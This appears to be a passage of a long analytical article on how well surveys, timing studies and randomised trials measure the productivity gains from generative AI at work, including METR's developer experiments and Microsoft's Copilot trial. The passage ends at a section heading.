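Lazer and colleagues asked American workers whether AI is currently making people who do work like theirs more productive. Of those who use AI for work at least once a month, 51% said yes, compared with 10% of other workers.

Users may be biased judges of AI because they took it up expecting it to help, and people rarely like to admit that a habit is a waste of time. They may also be overconfident. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* quotes Ognyanova, one of the researchers behind a survey of 5,154 adults, as saying that use seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Most participants in the study of donated chat histories misremembered what they used a chatbot for, and people who do so may not be good judges of what it achieves.

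An enthusiast would answer that users have at least tried AI. Workers who have never used a chatbot can only guess what one would do for their job, so the 10% figure for non-users may largely reflect ignorance. Users also seem to have mixed views, since about half of them did not say that AI is making people in their work more productive.

Both readings wrongly assume that the two groups are judging the same thing, when the question is about "work like theirs". If the users are mostly analysts and the others mostly roofers, AI may well help with the first kind of work and not the second, and everyone could be answering accurately. The 41-point gap would then reflect a difference between jobs, not bias or ignorance. A fairer test would compare users and non-users in the same occupation who do the same tasks. If the gap stayed wide, the two readings would be worth debating.

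Perceived value still helps predict who will keep using a tool, and a tool that its regular users find useless is probably useless to them. But perceived value can't measure the size of a gain, because "more productive" could mean saving anything from two minutes a day to half the working week.

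## Time savings as workers report them, and tests of those reports

Surveys can't time people at work, so researchers ask workers to compare their actual week with a hypothetical one without AI, then convert the answers into hours saved. The main American series of this kind comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which has asked about time savings since November 2024.

Respondents first report how many hours they worked last week and whether they used generative AI for their job. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), the researchers then remind AI users of that total, tell them to imagine a week without access to generative AI, and ask how many additional hours they would have needed "to complete the same amount of work". Nobody types in a number. Respondents choose a bracket, from less than one additional hour up to more than four,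 and Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, combine the answers into one percentage:

S = Σ sᵢ / Σ hᵢ

Here sᵢ is the number of additional hours worker i would have needed, hᵢ is the number of hours that worker actually worked, and both sums run over everyone with a job. For workers who didn't use AI that week, sᵢ is zero.

Workers reported that generative AI saved them an average of 2.17% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2026, after 2.16% in the first. In a 40-hour week, 2.17% is 52 minutes per worker. Most workers saved nothing, since only 39.2% had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which accompanies the St. Louis Fed's public database. Dividing 52 minutes by 0.392 gives 133 minutes per user, or about 5.5% of a 40-hour week.

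S has risen by half since the last quarter of 2024, when it was 1.41%. Most of that growth comes from new users. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of workers used AI in a given week, so the saving per user was about 5.0% of working hours. It has since grown by only a tenth, which is surprisingly little given how much the models improved in those eighteen months. New users may save less time than early adopters did, which would lower the average. Some of the growth is also not measured, because a worker whose saving goes from five hours to fifteen stays in the top bracket.

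### The spread behind the average

In November 2024, a third of users reported saving an hour or less in the week, 26% two hours, 20% three hours and 21% four hours or more. As one would expect, people who used AI more often reported saving more time. Of those who used it every workday, 33.5% reported saving at least four hours, compared with 11.5% of those who used it on one day.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, published in August 2026, reports on a March household survey with a similar question and a different sample. In that survey, 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of eleven job tasks, and 70% of those had done so in the previous week. Multiplying the two gives 38.5% of all workers, almost the same as in the Real-Time Population Survey, although the Census Bureau's definition of AI also covers older kinds such as voice recognition.

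| Time saved in the week | Share of that week's AI users |
|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

The last two rows improve on the Real-Time Population Survey, whose lowest bracket groups people who saved nothing with people who saved fifty minutes. That survey also has no bracket for people who lost time. The headline of the Census article describes tasks finished one to two hours faster, but respondents were describing a whole week's work, not each task.

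Calculating an average from brackets requires a guess about the top bracket. If everyone in the Census Bureau's top group saved five hours and everyone else saved the midpoint of their bracket, the average user saved about 1.8 hours. If everyone in the top group saved ten hours, the average is about 2.6. The guess about the top group, which is 15% of users, therefore changes the average by three-quarters of an hour, more than the difference between the two surveys.

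Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported in November that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most say that collaboration and mental effort haven't changed. This is consistent with what most people use AI for at work, which is also searching and writing. In response to an earlier, vaguer Gallup question, 65% of employees in organisations that have adopted AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency, and fewer than one in ten said it had harmed their work. That 65% includes people who seldom or never use AI themselves.

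### How carefully people answer

The Real-Time Population Survey recruits through Qualtrics, which invites people from an online panel of about 15 million rather than drawing a random sample. Participants receive between $1.65 and $2.75 for finishing. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey, and the results agree closely with official figures on earnings, hours, industry and time in the job. This is good evidence that the respondents resemble ordinary workers, but little evidence that their answers on time saved are accurate, because there is no official figure to compare those answers with.

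To filter out careless respondents, the researchers drop anyone who finishes in less than half the usual time or won't promise to give their best answers, and Qualtrics then removes about another 10% whose answers look suspicious. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, describes an August 2025 experiment that suggests some careless answers still get through. Until then, the survey had begun by asking whether people had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the questions about using it. The researchers gave a random group of respondents a version that began with use instead. In the old version, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the new one.

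Bick and colleagues suspect that some people said they hadn't heard of generative AI because they guessed they would then get fewer questions. To correct for this, the researchers raised their 2024 estimates of use by five to six percentage points. People who give a false answer to shorten a survey probably don't spend long imagining how their week would have gone without AI.

### Faster work and more valuable work

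Even careful respondents can disagree about what "the same amount of work" means, because AI changes which work people do. Suppose a consultant has two kinds of task. Task A, a site visit, takes 4 hours with or without AI and is worth 4 units to the client. Task B, an interactive chart of the findings, takes 10 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, and is worth 2 units. The client can use at most eight charts a week.

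Without AI, the consultant spends all 40 hours on ten site visits, because an hour of visits earns 1 unit and an hour spent on charts earns only a fifth of a unit. With AI, an hour spent on charts earns 2 units, so the consultant makes all eight charts and spends the other 32 hours on eight visits.

| What to compare | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (ten A) | 40 hours | 40 hours | 1.0x |
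| Time for the new tasks (eight A, eight B) | 112 hours | 40 hours | 2.8x |
| Value of a 40-hour week | 40 units | 48 units | 1.2x |

The speed gain is how many times longer the work done with AI would have taken without it, here 2.8x. The value gain is how much more the same hours of work are worth with AI to whoever wants the work done, here 1.2x. If asked the survey's question, this consultant could truthfully answer 72 additional hours, because this week's tasks would have taken 112 hours without AI instead of 40. The consultant could also truthfully answer eight hours, because two more site visits, which take eight hours in total, would have made up the lost value.

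In a note on the productivity effects of AI, METR (2026) explains that under some simplifying assumptions the three measures always come in the same order:

gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

The value gain is at least as large as the speed gain on the old tasks, because the consultant could have kept doing those tasks at the new speed. It is no larger than the speed gain on the new mix of tasks. Without AI, the consultant could have completed only 1/2.8 of the new mix in a 40-hour week, worth about 17 units, but chose ten site visits instead, so the visits must have been worth at least that much. Economists derived the same inequalities a century ago for the cost of living, where price changes alter what people buy much as AI alters what they do.

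*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind the note. A person with a fixed number of hours chooses how much of each task to do so as to get the most total value. The model assumes the person knows how much AI helps with each task. METR points out that the order may not hold when people act on mistaken beliefs about how much AI helps.

The choice of measure matters more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. METR gives the example of a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code. If AI doubles the speed of coding and does nothing for documents, the gain is 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, so any of the measures will do. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the gains are 67% and 200%. The value gain is 124% if the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the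 number of documents and the number of pieces of code. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". A worker with many of these will report a very large speed gain but a modest value gain.

The same problem affects estimates from chat logs. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory, whose method METR describes, started from the finding that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks in the economy, weighted by pay. They had a language model estimate how long the work in each chat would have taken with and without Claude, and found a time saving of 80%, or a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by ln 5 gives a productivity gain of roughly 17%, which METR thinks is probably too high. Someone who writes memos for a living may well work five times as fast on the memos they give Claude, but those are the memos that suit it, and they may include some that nobody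 would otherwise have written. The rest of the memos may not speed up as much.

### What technical workers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, mostly academics, software engineers, researchers, founders and managers, how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median reported speed gain was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months people would have needed without AI to match the value of last month's work, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median value gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the three questions.

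Two of the value questions should have given matching answers, because someone who would have produced half the value in a month without AI would need about two months to produce all of it. The answers differed enough to surprise METR, which suggests that people find it hard to imagine their work without AI, however the question is worded.

A 3x speed gain can come from a large gain on a few tasks while the rest take as long as before. In METR's example, a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else at the old speed. The speed gain for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if the website hardly matters to the research. METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the answers about speed and value weren't further apart.

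These figures are far higher than those in the Real-Time Population Survey. At a 3x speed gain, the work done in a 40-hour week would take 80 more hours without AI, while the average user in that survey reported saving about two hours a week. Programmers and researchers have more to gain from AI than most workers, and a saving of 80 hours would fall in the survey's top bracket, "more than four".

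METR did not sample at random, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part.

METR also examined the seven respondents who had reported at least two value gains of 10x or more. It could find work that two of them had published with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven clearly had AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this person had gained more in speed and quantity than in value. METR's own employees, who knew that people had overestimated their gains in an earlier METR experiment, reported the lowest value gains.

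### Sixteen programmers and a clock

METR ran that experiment in early 2025. According to its summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a maker of mathematics videos, the participants were 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 real tasks from these projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

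With AI, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast before the trial that AI would speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had. METR puts the perceived speed-up at about 32%, so they believed that a task taking 100 minutes without AI took about 76 minutes with it, when it actually took about 119.

The interval for the slowdown is wide, and a sample of 16 people is too small to tell us much about programmers in general. But the developers misjudged their speed by much more than that uncertainty. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 102 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took 76. The choice between speed and value can't explain the error either, because METR says the developers didn't seem to change which tasks they did.

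AI might have slowed them down because people who have worked on a piece of software for five years already have most of the information a tool would need to gather, and they notice more of its mistakes. A newcomer to the project could have saved time with the same tools.

In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent, looking back, put their value gain in March 2025 at 1.3x. That is almost exactly the gain the developers perceived at the time, although timing showed that they were slower. The two groups were different people doing different work, so this doesn't prove that the survey answers were wrong. But the 2x that respondents reported for March 2026 and the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 rest on the same kind of judgement. METR still thinks that averages of this size could be right, but also that respondents might have given lower figures if they had thought about the question for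 longer.

A second trial, in late 2025, can't settle the question, because some developers avoided tasks they would have to do without AI. Some also told METR that they had chosen different kinds of task to suit the newer tools, so differences in time may not reflect differences in value.

### The seconds that people leave out

Yu and colleagues made the same comparison with many more people and much smaller tasks. Their second study reused the 24 short tasks from their first, such as correcting a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. In it, 600 people read task descriptions and predicted how long they would need alone and with help. Another 1,001 people did the tasks and were randomly assigned to work alone or to send at least one prompt to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A hidden timer recorded how long each of them took.

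| Average time per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People were good at predicting how long they would take on their own, but with AI they took twice as long as they predicted. The measured saving from using AI was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero. On the easy versions of the tasks, people who used AI were 10 seconds slower than people who worked alone.

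Some of the predictors had to imagine help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected it to save only about 11 seconds, so the optimism about AI didn't extend to help in general.

Yu and colleagues divide the time that a task takes with AI into three parts:

t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R

t_P is the time it takes to write the prompt, t_M the time the model needs to produce its answer, and t_R the time the user spends reading the answer and doing something with it. Prompting took 48.7 seconds on average and dealing with the answer took 37.6. The predicted total, 43.3 seconds, is less than prompting alone took. Copying didn't help much, although 41% of prompts were simply the instructions pasted into the chat window.

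People seem to think of the moment when the answer appears and forget the steps before and after it. The researchers didn't ask the predictors which steps they had in mind, so this is an inference from the totals, but it fits them well. AI may also make time seem to pass faster. People who used it rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, against 2.36 for those who worked without it, and someone who finishes a task less tired may assume they finished sooner. This effect may matter less in offices, where most of Gallup's frequent users noticed no change in mental effort.

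Ruth, who drafts customer letters with a chatbot, saves twenty minutes of writing a day and spends eight minutes checking the drafts. In a survey, she would report saving 100 minutes per five-day week if she thought only of the writing, and 60 if she remembered to subtract the checking.

### Whether practice corrects the error

Experience with AI may not teach people how long it takes. In Yu and colleagues' third study, 592 people started with two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or only a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, even though people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer than people who didn't.

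Another explanation is that people learned from working alone how quick the tasks were, but learned nothing from using AI. The results for use don't support this, because people who had started alone used AI about as often as those who had only filled in the questionnaire. The difference therefore came from starting with AI.

The shift in judgement was small, an estimated 0.34 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured it within the same session. They acknowledge that some participants may have just kept doing what they had been doing. A habit that lasts a few minutes is weak evidence about people who have used chatbots for years. If years of use steadily inflated people's sense of the time they save, the saving per user reported in the Real-Time Population Survey should have risen quickly, but it has risen by only a tenth since late 2024.

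### From seconds to a working week

The expected saving of 55.7 seconds was more than seven times the actual saving of 7.5 seconds, but applying that ratio to the 52 minutes from the Real-Time Population Survey would be a mistake. The tasks were tiny, so the time spent prompting and reading could cancel out almost all of the saving. On a job that takes an hour by hand, a minute and a half spent using the chat window hardly matters.

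How much workers overstate their time savings depends on whether the error grows with the length of the task. If the gap between predicted and actual time with AI stays at about 43 seconds per task, someone who uses a chatbot 50 times a week would overstate their weekly saving by about 36 minutes. That is about a quarter of the 133 minutes that the average user reports, a serious error that still leaves most of the saving. If the gap grows with the task, the reported saving could disappear altogether.

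METR's trial suggests that the error grows with the length of the task, since the developers' tasks were much longer than those in Yu and colleagues' study and their beliefs about time savings were still wrong by more than 40 percentage points. But programmers can lose time with AI in ways that someone writing an email can't, for instance by trying to repair code that would have been quicker to write from scratch. It isn't clear whether most office work is more like programming or writing emails.

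Bick and colleagues have compared their survey with experiments in another way, by working out how much time people save per hour of AI use:

γ = (share of work hours saved) / (share of work hours spent using AI)

Bick and colleagues divide the share of work hours saved (2.1%) by the share of hours spent using AI (7.0%), both weighted by pay, and get 0.30 for November 2024. This means an hour of work with AI produces 30% more than an hour without it. The average gain in four randomised experiments was 27%. Recent figures without the pay weights give much the same ratio. According to the FRED Blog, workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026 and saved 2.17% of their hours, or about 21 minutes per hour of use.

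The agreement with experiments is only partly reassuring. Respondents report the time they spend using AI in ranges, which give only a lower and an upper bound. When the St. Louis Fed first published the November 2024 results, the bounds were 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours, and the saving was 1.4%. γ, the saving divided by the time spent using AI, could therefore be anything from 0.26 to more than 1. Bick and colleagues used the midpoint of the bounds, and a different choice would have removed the agreement. The experiments also measured selected tasks, while the survey covers everything people used AI for. METR, which looked at a wider range of research, concluded that surveys have tended to show larger gains than workplace experiments.

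### What the tests can't reach

Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, as METR notes. If a 2026 survey finds a larger gain than a 2024 experiment, it is probably both because respondents exaggerate and because the tools have improved. The programmers in METR's trial used AI tools from early 2025, before software agents could finish long projects on their own, and the same 16 people might well be faster with today's tools. Better tools wouldn't necessarily make them better judges of their own speed, though. When an agent works unattended for an hour, it may be even harder to estimate how long the job would have taken by hand.

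Yu and colleagues measured only very short tasks. Before comparing times, they removed poor answers, which made up 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% of answers from people using AI. In an office, someone would have to correct those answers, so AI may save more time on some tasks than they measured.

Both studies compare averages, so neither can show whose predictions were wrong, although about half of the people who made predictions in the second study also did the tasks. A survey could correct for the error if a minority of enthusiasts make most of it, but if nearly everyone makes it, even a modest estimate from one person is unreliable.

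To find out which is true, a study has to collect people's estimates and time the same people on the same work. METR knows of only one study that has done this in a real workplace, its own trial with 16 developers. It now wants to survey the same respondents repeatedly, which would show whether the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 matches what they report then, but both figures would still be their own estimates.

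## Randomised trials of AI at work

METR randomly chose which tasks its developers could use AI for. The tasks they did without AI showed roughly how long the others would have taken without it, which let METR detect the error in the developers' self-reports.

Random assignment works because who gets the AI tool doesn't depend on how keen, skilled or overworked each worker is. With enough workers, the group without the tool shows roughly how the other group would have done without it, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the tool's effect, with some chance error.

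*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) divides randomised trials into laboratory and field experiments. Laboratory experiments have recruited participants work under tightly controlled conditions, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference. Field experiments study people doing their normal jobs, so the results are a better guide to ordinary work.

### Being offered a tool and using it

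An employer can hand out licences at random but can't make anyone use them. Field experiments therefore start with the effect of the offer, which is the difference between everyone who was offered the tool and everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. The effect of use follows from it:

effect of use = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the average outcomes with and without the offer, and D₁ and D₀ are the shares of each group that used the tool. The numerator is the offer's effect on the average outcome, and the denominator is the increase in the share using the tool that the offer caused.

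Suppose a firm offers a chatbot to 100 randomly chosen clerks out of 200. Sixty of them use it, and so do ten of the other hundred, through private accounts. Clerks who got the offer spend an average of 9 hours a week on correspondence, and the others spend 10. The offer saved an hour per clerk and raised use by 50 percentage points, so using the chatbot saves 1 ÷ 0.5, or two, hours a week. Comparing the sixty users with the forty who ignored the offer would be a mistake, because people who take up a tool differ from people who don't.

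The division is valid only if the offer changes the outcome solely through use. If the licence came with a training day on handling email, the chatbot's estimated effect would include whatever the clerks learned there. The offer also must not put anyone off using the tool. Even then, the two hours apply only to the people who used the chatbot because of the offer, not to the ten in every hundred who would have used one anyway or the forty who wouldn't use one even with the offer.

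A firm deciding whether to buy licences for all its staff needs to know the effect of offering the tool, since it will also pay for licences that go unused. The effect of using the tool is what matters to a worker deciding whether to use it.

### What the first trials led people to expect

Early studies found large effects, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises the best-known ones. Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT saved a lot of time on professional writing, mainly for less skilled writers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant made customer-support agents 14% to 15% more productive, and made novices 34% more productive. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped management consultants with some tasks but did harm on others that looked similar, a pattern they called the "jagged frontier". Programmers with GitHub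 Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a set task 56% faster.

Cui and colleagues ran field trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Output rose by 26%, but *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that most of the gain came from junior developers and that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

From these figures, a reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected AI to raise office workers' output by 15% to 50%, with beginners gaining the most. But Microsoft (2024) found in one of its own trials that Copilot users thought they had saved 36 minutes when the measured saving was 12. Later field trials with programmers had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites some that found no significant change in merged pull requests (pieces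 of code that a project has accepted) and another that found a significant rise.

### Copilot in 66 firms

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 office workers in many occupations, whereas most earlier trials had covered only one. They tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside Outlook, Teams and Word. Between September 2023 and October 2024, each of 66 large firms could buy only 300 licences. Microsoft required the firms it recruited to allocate at least 50 of these at random among at least twice as many workers. Half of the workers got a licence, which they could use or ignore, and the researchers followed most of them for six months.

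Microsoft's software logged when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, so nobody had to fill in a timesheet. If someone stopped reading emails for 15 minutes, the researchers counted the email session as over. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant change, and regular use means using Copilot in more than half of the weeks.

| Hours a week | Before the trial | Effect of the offer | Effect of regular use |
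|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3* | −3.6* |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3* | −0.8* |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4* | +4.0* |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Another version of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* estimates that using Copilot cut time spent on email by two hours a week. It counts as users the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial. Both estimates come from the same experiment, so the difference between two hours and 3.6 is mostly due to who counts as a user.

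The higher figure probably overstates what regular users saved. The offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 divided by 3.6). Another 10% of licence holders never opened Copilot, which leaves roughly 54% who used it occasionally. The formula counts them as non-users and attributes any time they saved to the regular users. If each occasional user saved half an hour, regular users saved about 2.8 hours.

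Little else changed. Regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did the same correspondence in less time. Their time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot most in Teams. People finished documents they worked on together about 25% sooner, but they didn't produce more documents overall.

Dillon and colleagues think the reason is coordination. A worker can decide alone how to handle an inbox, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it. The median worker had only one close colleague with a licence. They tested this by comparing workers who had many licensed colleagues with workers who had few, and found no significant difference. The test was weak, though, because even in the group with many, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

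How much people used Copilot depended heavily on where they worked. Licence holders used it in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. Differences between firms explained about a quarter of the variation between individuals, more than twice as much as people's earlier working habits did. The estimated effect of offering a licence therefore depends partly on how well employers introduced the tool, which the researchers couldn't observe.

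The participants weren't typical of their firms either. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial because a participant had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. Workers without one could still use ChatGPT, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had. The researchers never saw what anyone wrote, so they can't tell whether the emails got better or worse. Some reading may also have moved from Outlook to Copilot's separate chat window.

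Microsoft ran the trial and employed three of the four researchers. It reviewed the paper for privacy, but the researchers had full discretion over the results. They reported the lack of change in meetings and documents as plainly as the time saved on email, which counts in their favour.

### Designers, freelancers and the companies that test their own tools

Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites, published a trial of its own AI tool in September 2026. The tool, Figma Make, turns typed instructions into a working design. For *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers through an outside research firm and gave a random half of each group access to the tool. Everyone tried to make the same three changes to a social media app: convert it to dark mode, add an option to a menu, and build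 a comments panel that opened on a click. A moderator stopped the clock only when the result matched a picture of the finished design.

The tool cut completion times by about 20%. The next table shows the minutes and seconds saved by people who finished, and an asterisk again marks statistically significant results.

| Task | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | −1:21 | 3:13 |
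| Menu option | 1:10 | 4:34* |
| Comment panel | 7:41* | 15:00* |
| All three | 7:30* | 22:46* |

The designers' total only just reaches significance (p = 0.049). In another of the researchers' models, the saving falls to about three minutes and isn't significant, and they conclude that the trial found no clear overall saving for designers. There may still have been one. With only 25 designers in each group, the 95% interval around the three minutes runs from about ten minutes saved to four minutes lost.

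The time saving for product managers may be larger than the table shows. Stewart and colleagues timed only completed tasks, and product managers with the tool were 38 percentage points more likely to finish the comment panel. Those who finished without the tool were probably more capable on average than the larger group who finished with it, so comparing the two groups' times would understate the saving.

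*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent for Microsoft's Entra, software that controls who may log in to a company's systems. People without the agent may give up early on a hard task, which makes them look fast. For two kinds of task, the researchers therefore calculated how much longer the control group would have needed to be as accurate as the people with the agent. The participants were freelancers, and both groups could use any other AI tools they liked, so the trial measured the value of this agent to people who already had chatbots.

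*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that gave over 500 consultants, analysts and managers one of thirteen AI models or none, to compare newer models with older ones. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, took the AI assistant away after the main task to see whether the gain lasted. Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model, and found that the gains were positive on average but very uneven.

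Companies that make AI tools have paid for much of this evidence, because they have the software, the logs and the customers. A sponsor can get a favourable result without altering any data, because it chooses the tasks and when to test. METR's trials get so much attention partly because it doesn't sell AI tools.

### METR's late-2025 trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR paid them $50 an hour and, as in the first trial, randomly chose which of their own tasks they could use AI for. The developers described each task to METR before this random assignment and recorded their own times. METR collected more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

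Coding tasks can take ten minutes or two days, so comparing raw averages would produce a very noisy estimate. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis of the published data, infers that METR dealt with this by using the developers' own forecasts:

log T = a + b · log F + c · A

T is the time a task took. F is the developer's forecast, made before the draw, of how long it would take without AI. A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't. The formula compares tasks that developers expected to take equally long, and the percentage change in time is e^c − 1.

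| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' result is very different from the 19% slowdown in early 2025. Better tools are the obvious explanation, though only 10 of the original 16 developers came back.

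METR thinks both figures understate the gain, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost the people who expected most from AI. METR also paid less than the $150 an hour it had paid in the first trial, which probably made this worse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk being assigned to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, it saves 20% overall. If the developer holds back those two, the measured saving would be 5%.

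Some developers left tasks unfinished, which may bias the estimate in the same direction, because leaving out the longest tasks would make working by hand look quicker than it is.

Time records could be wrong in either direction, because developers who used software agents often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a task takes forty minutes, logging all of it makes AI look slow, while logging only the five minutes spent giving instructions makes it look very fast. Developers also said that the finished work sometimes differed, for example in how many tests they wrote, so even accurate times wouldn't have been for equivalent work.

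The argument for a larger gain relies on developers having held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a great deal, but developers' expectations had been badly wrong in the first trial. TFD's reanalysis offers a partial check. AI cut the time taken by about 6% across all tasks, by 12% where a developer had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks. The forecasts did pick out tasks where AI helped more, but the difference was modest.

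TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, which raised the saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speed-up. Half is probably too high for the missing tasks, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back *some* of their work. But nobody has data on the tasks that developers never submitted, and a few as extreme as the twenty-hour job could affect the estimate more than all the rest. METR calls its results very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

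### Other ways to run the experiment

METR is considering several new designs, including fixed tasks, assigning each person to one condition, and shorter studies with higher pay. Firms can also give the tool to everyone, but in random order.

| Design | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks, the same for everyone | Nobody can hold back a task | The tasks may not resemble anyone's job |
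| Each person works with AI or without it throughout | People have less reason to choose tasks strategically, and can reorganise their work around the tool | Keen users refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |
| Staggered roll-out in random order | Fewer people refuse, because everyone gets the tool in the end | The comparison ends when the last group starts, and the tool may change between groups |
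| Short, intensive, well-paid study | More people follow the rules | People have no time to form new habits |

Assigning whole people is less precise because tasks by the same person resemble one another. A standard formula gives the number of independent tasks that a trial is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number per person, and ρ is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between people. METR's 57 developers did about 14 tasks each. If ρ were 0.3, their 800 tasks would give about as much information as 160 independent tasks.

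Another problem is that coworkers copy one another. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied how Microsoft's engineers took up coding agents in early 2026. An engineer's odds of trying the new tool were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it as when none did. In a trial, engineers without access who work among users may find a way to use AI too, which would shrink the measured effect.

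*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising whole groups when people influence one another, checking who actually uses AI, and keeping the same version of the model throughout. It also sets a stricter threshold than usual for new claims, p < 0.005. Figma's overall saving meets that threshold (p = 0.0014), but the saving for its designers does not.

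Randomising teams or offices is also very expensive. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that the firms willing to do it are mostly large and rich, so the smaller workplaces where most people work go unstudied.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a short experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while another 345 answered every chat themselves. After 17 days and 680,676 chats, Alibaba gave the system to everyone. A trial this short costs the firm little, but it can't measure the tool's effect after workers have had months to get used to it, because by then no one is working without it.

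Some researchers do not use random assignment. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Their logs cover tens of thousands of engineers, and the study did not require anyone to work without AI. But the engineers chose whether to start using the agents, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes one of the two tools studied.

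### A task and a job

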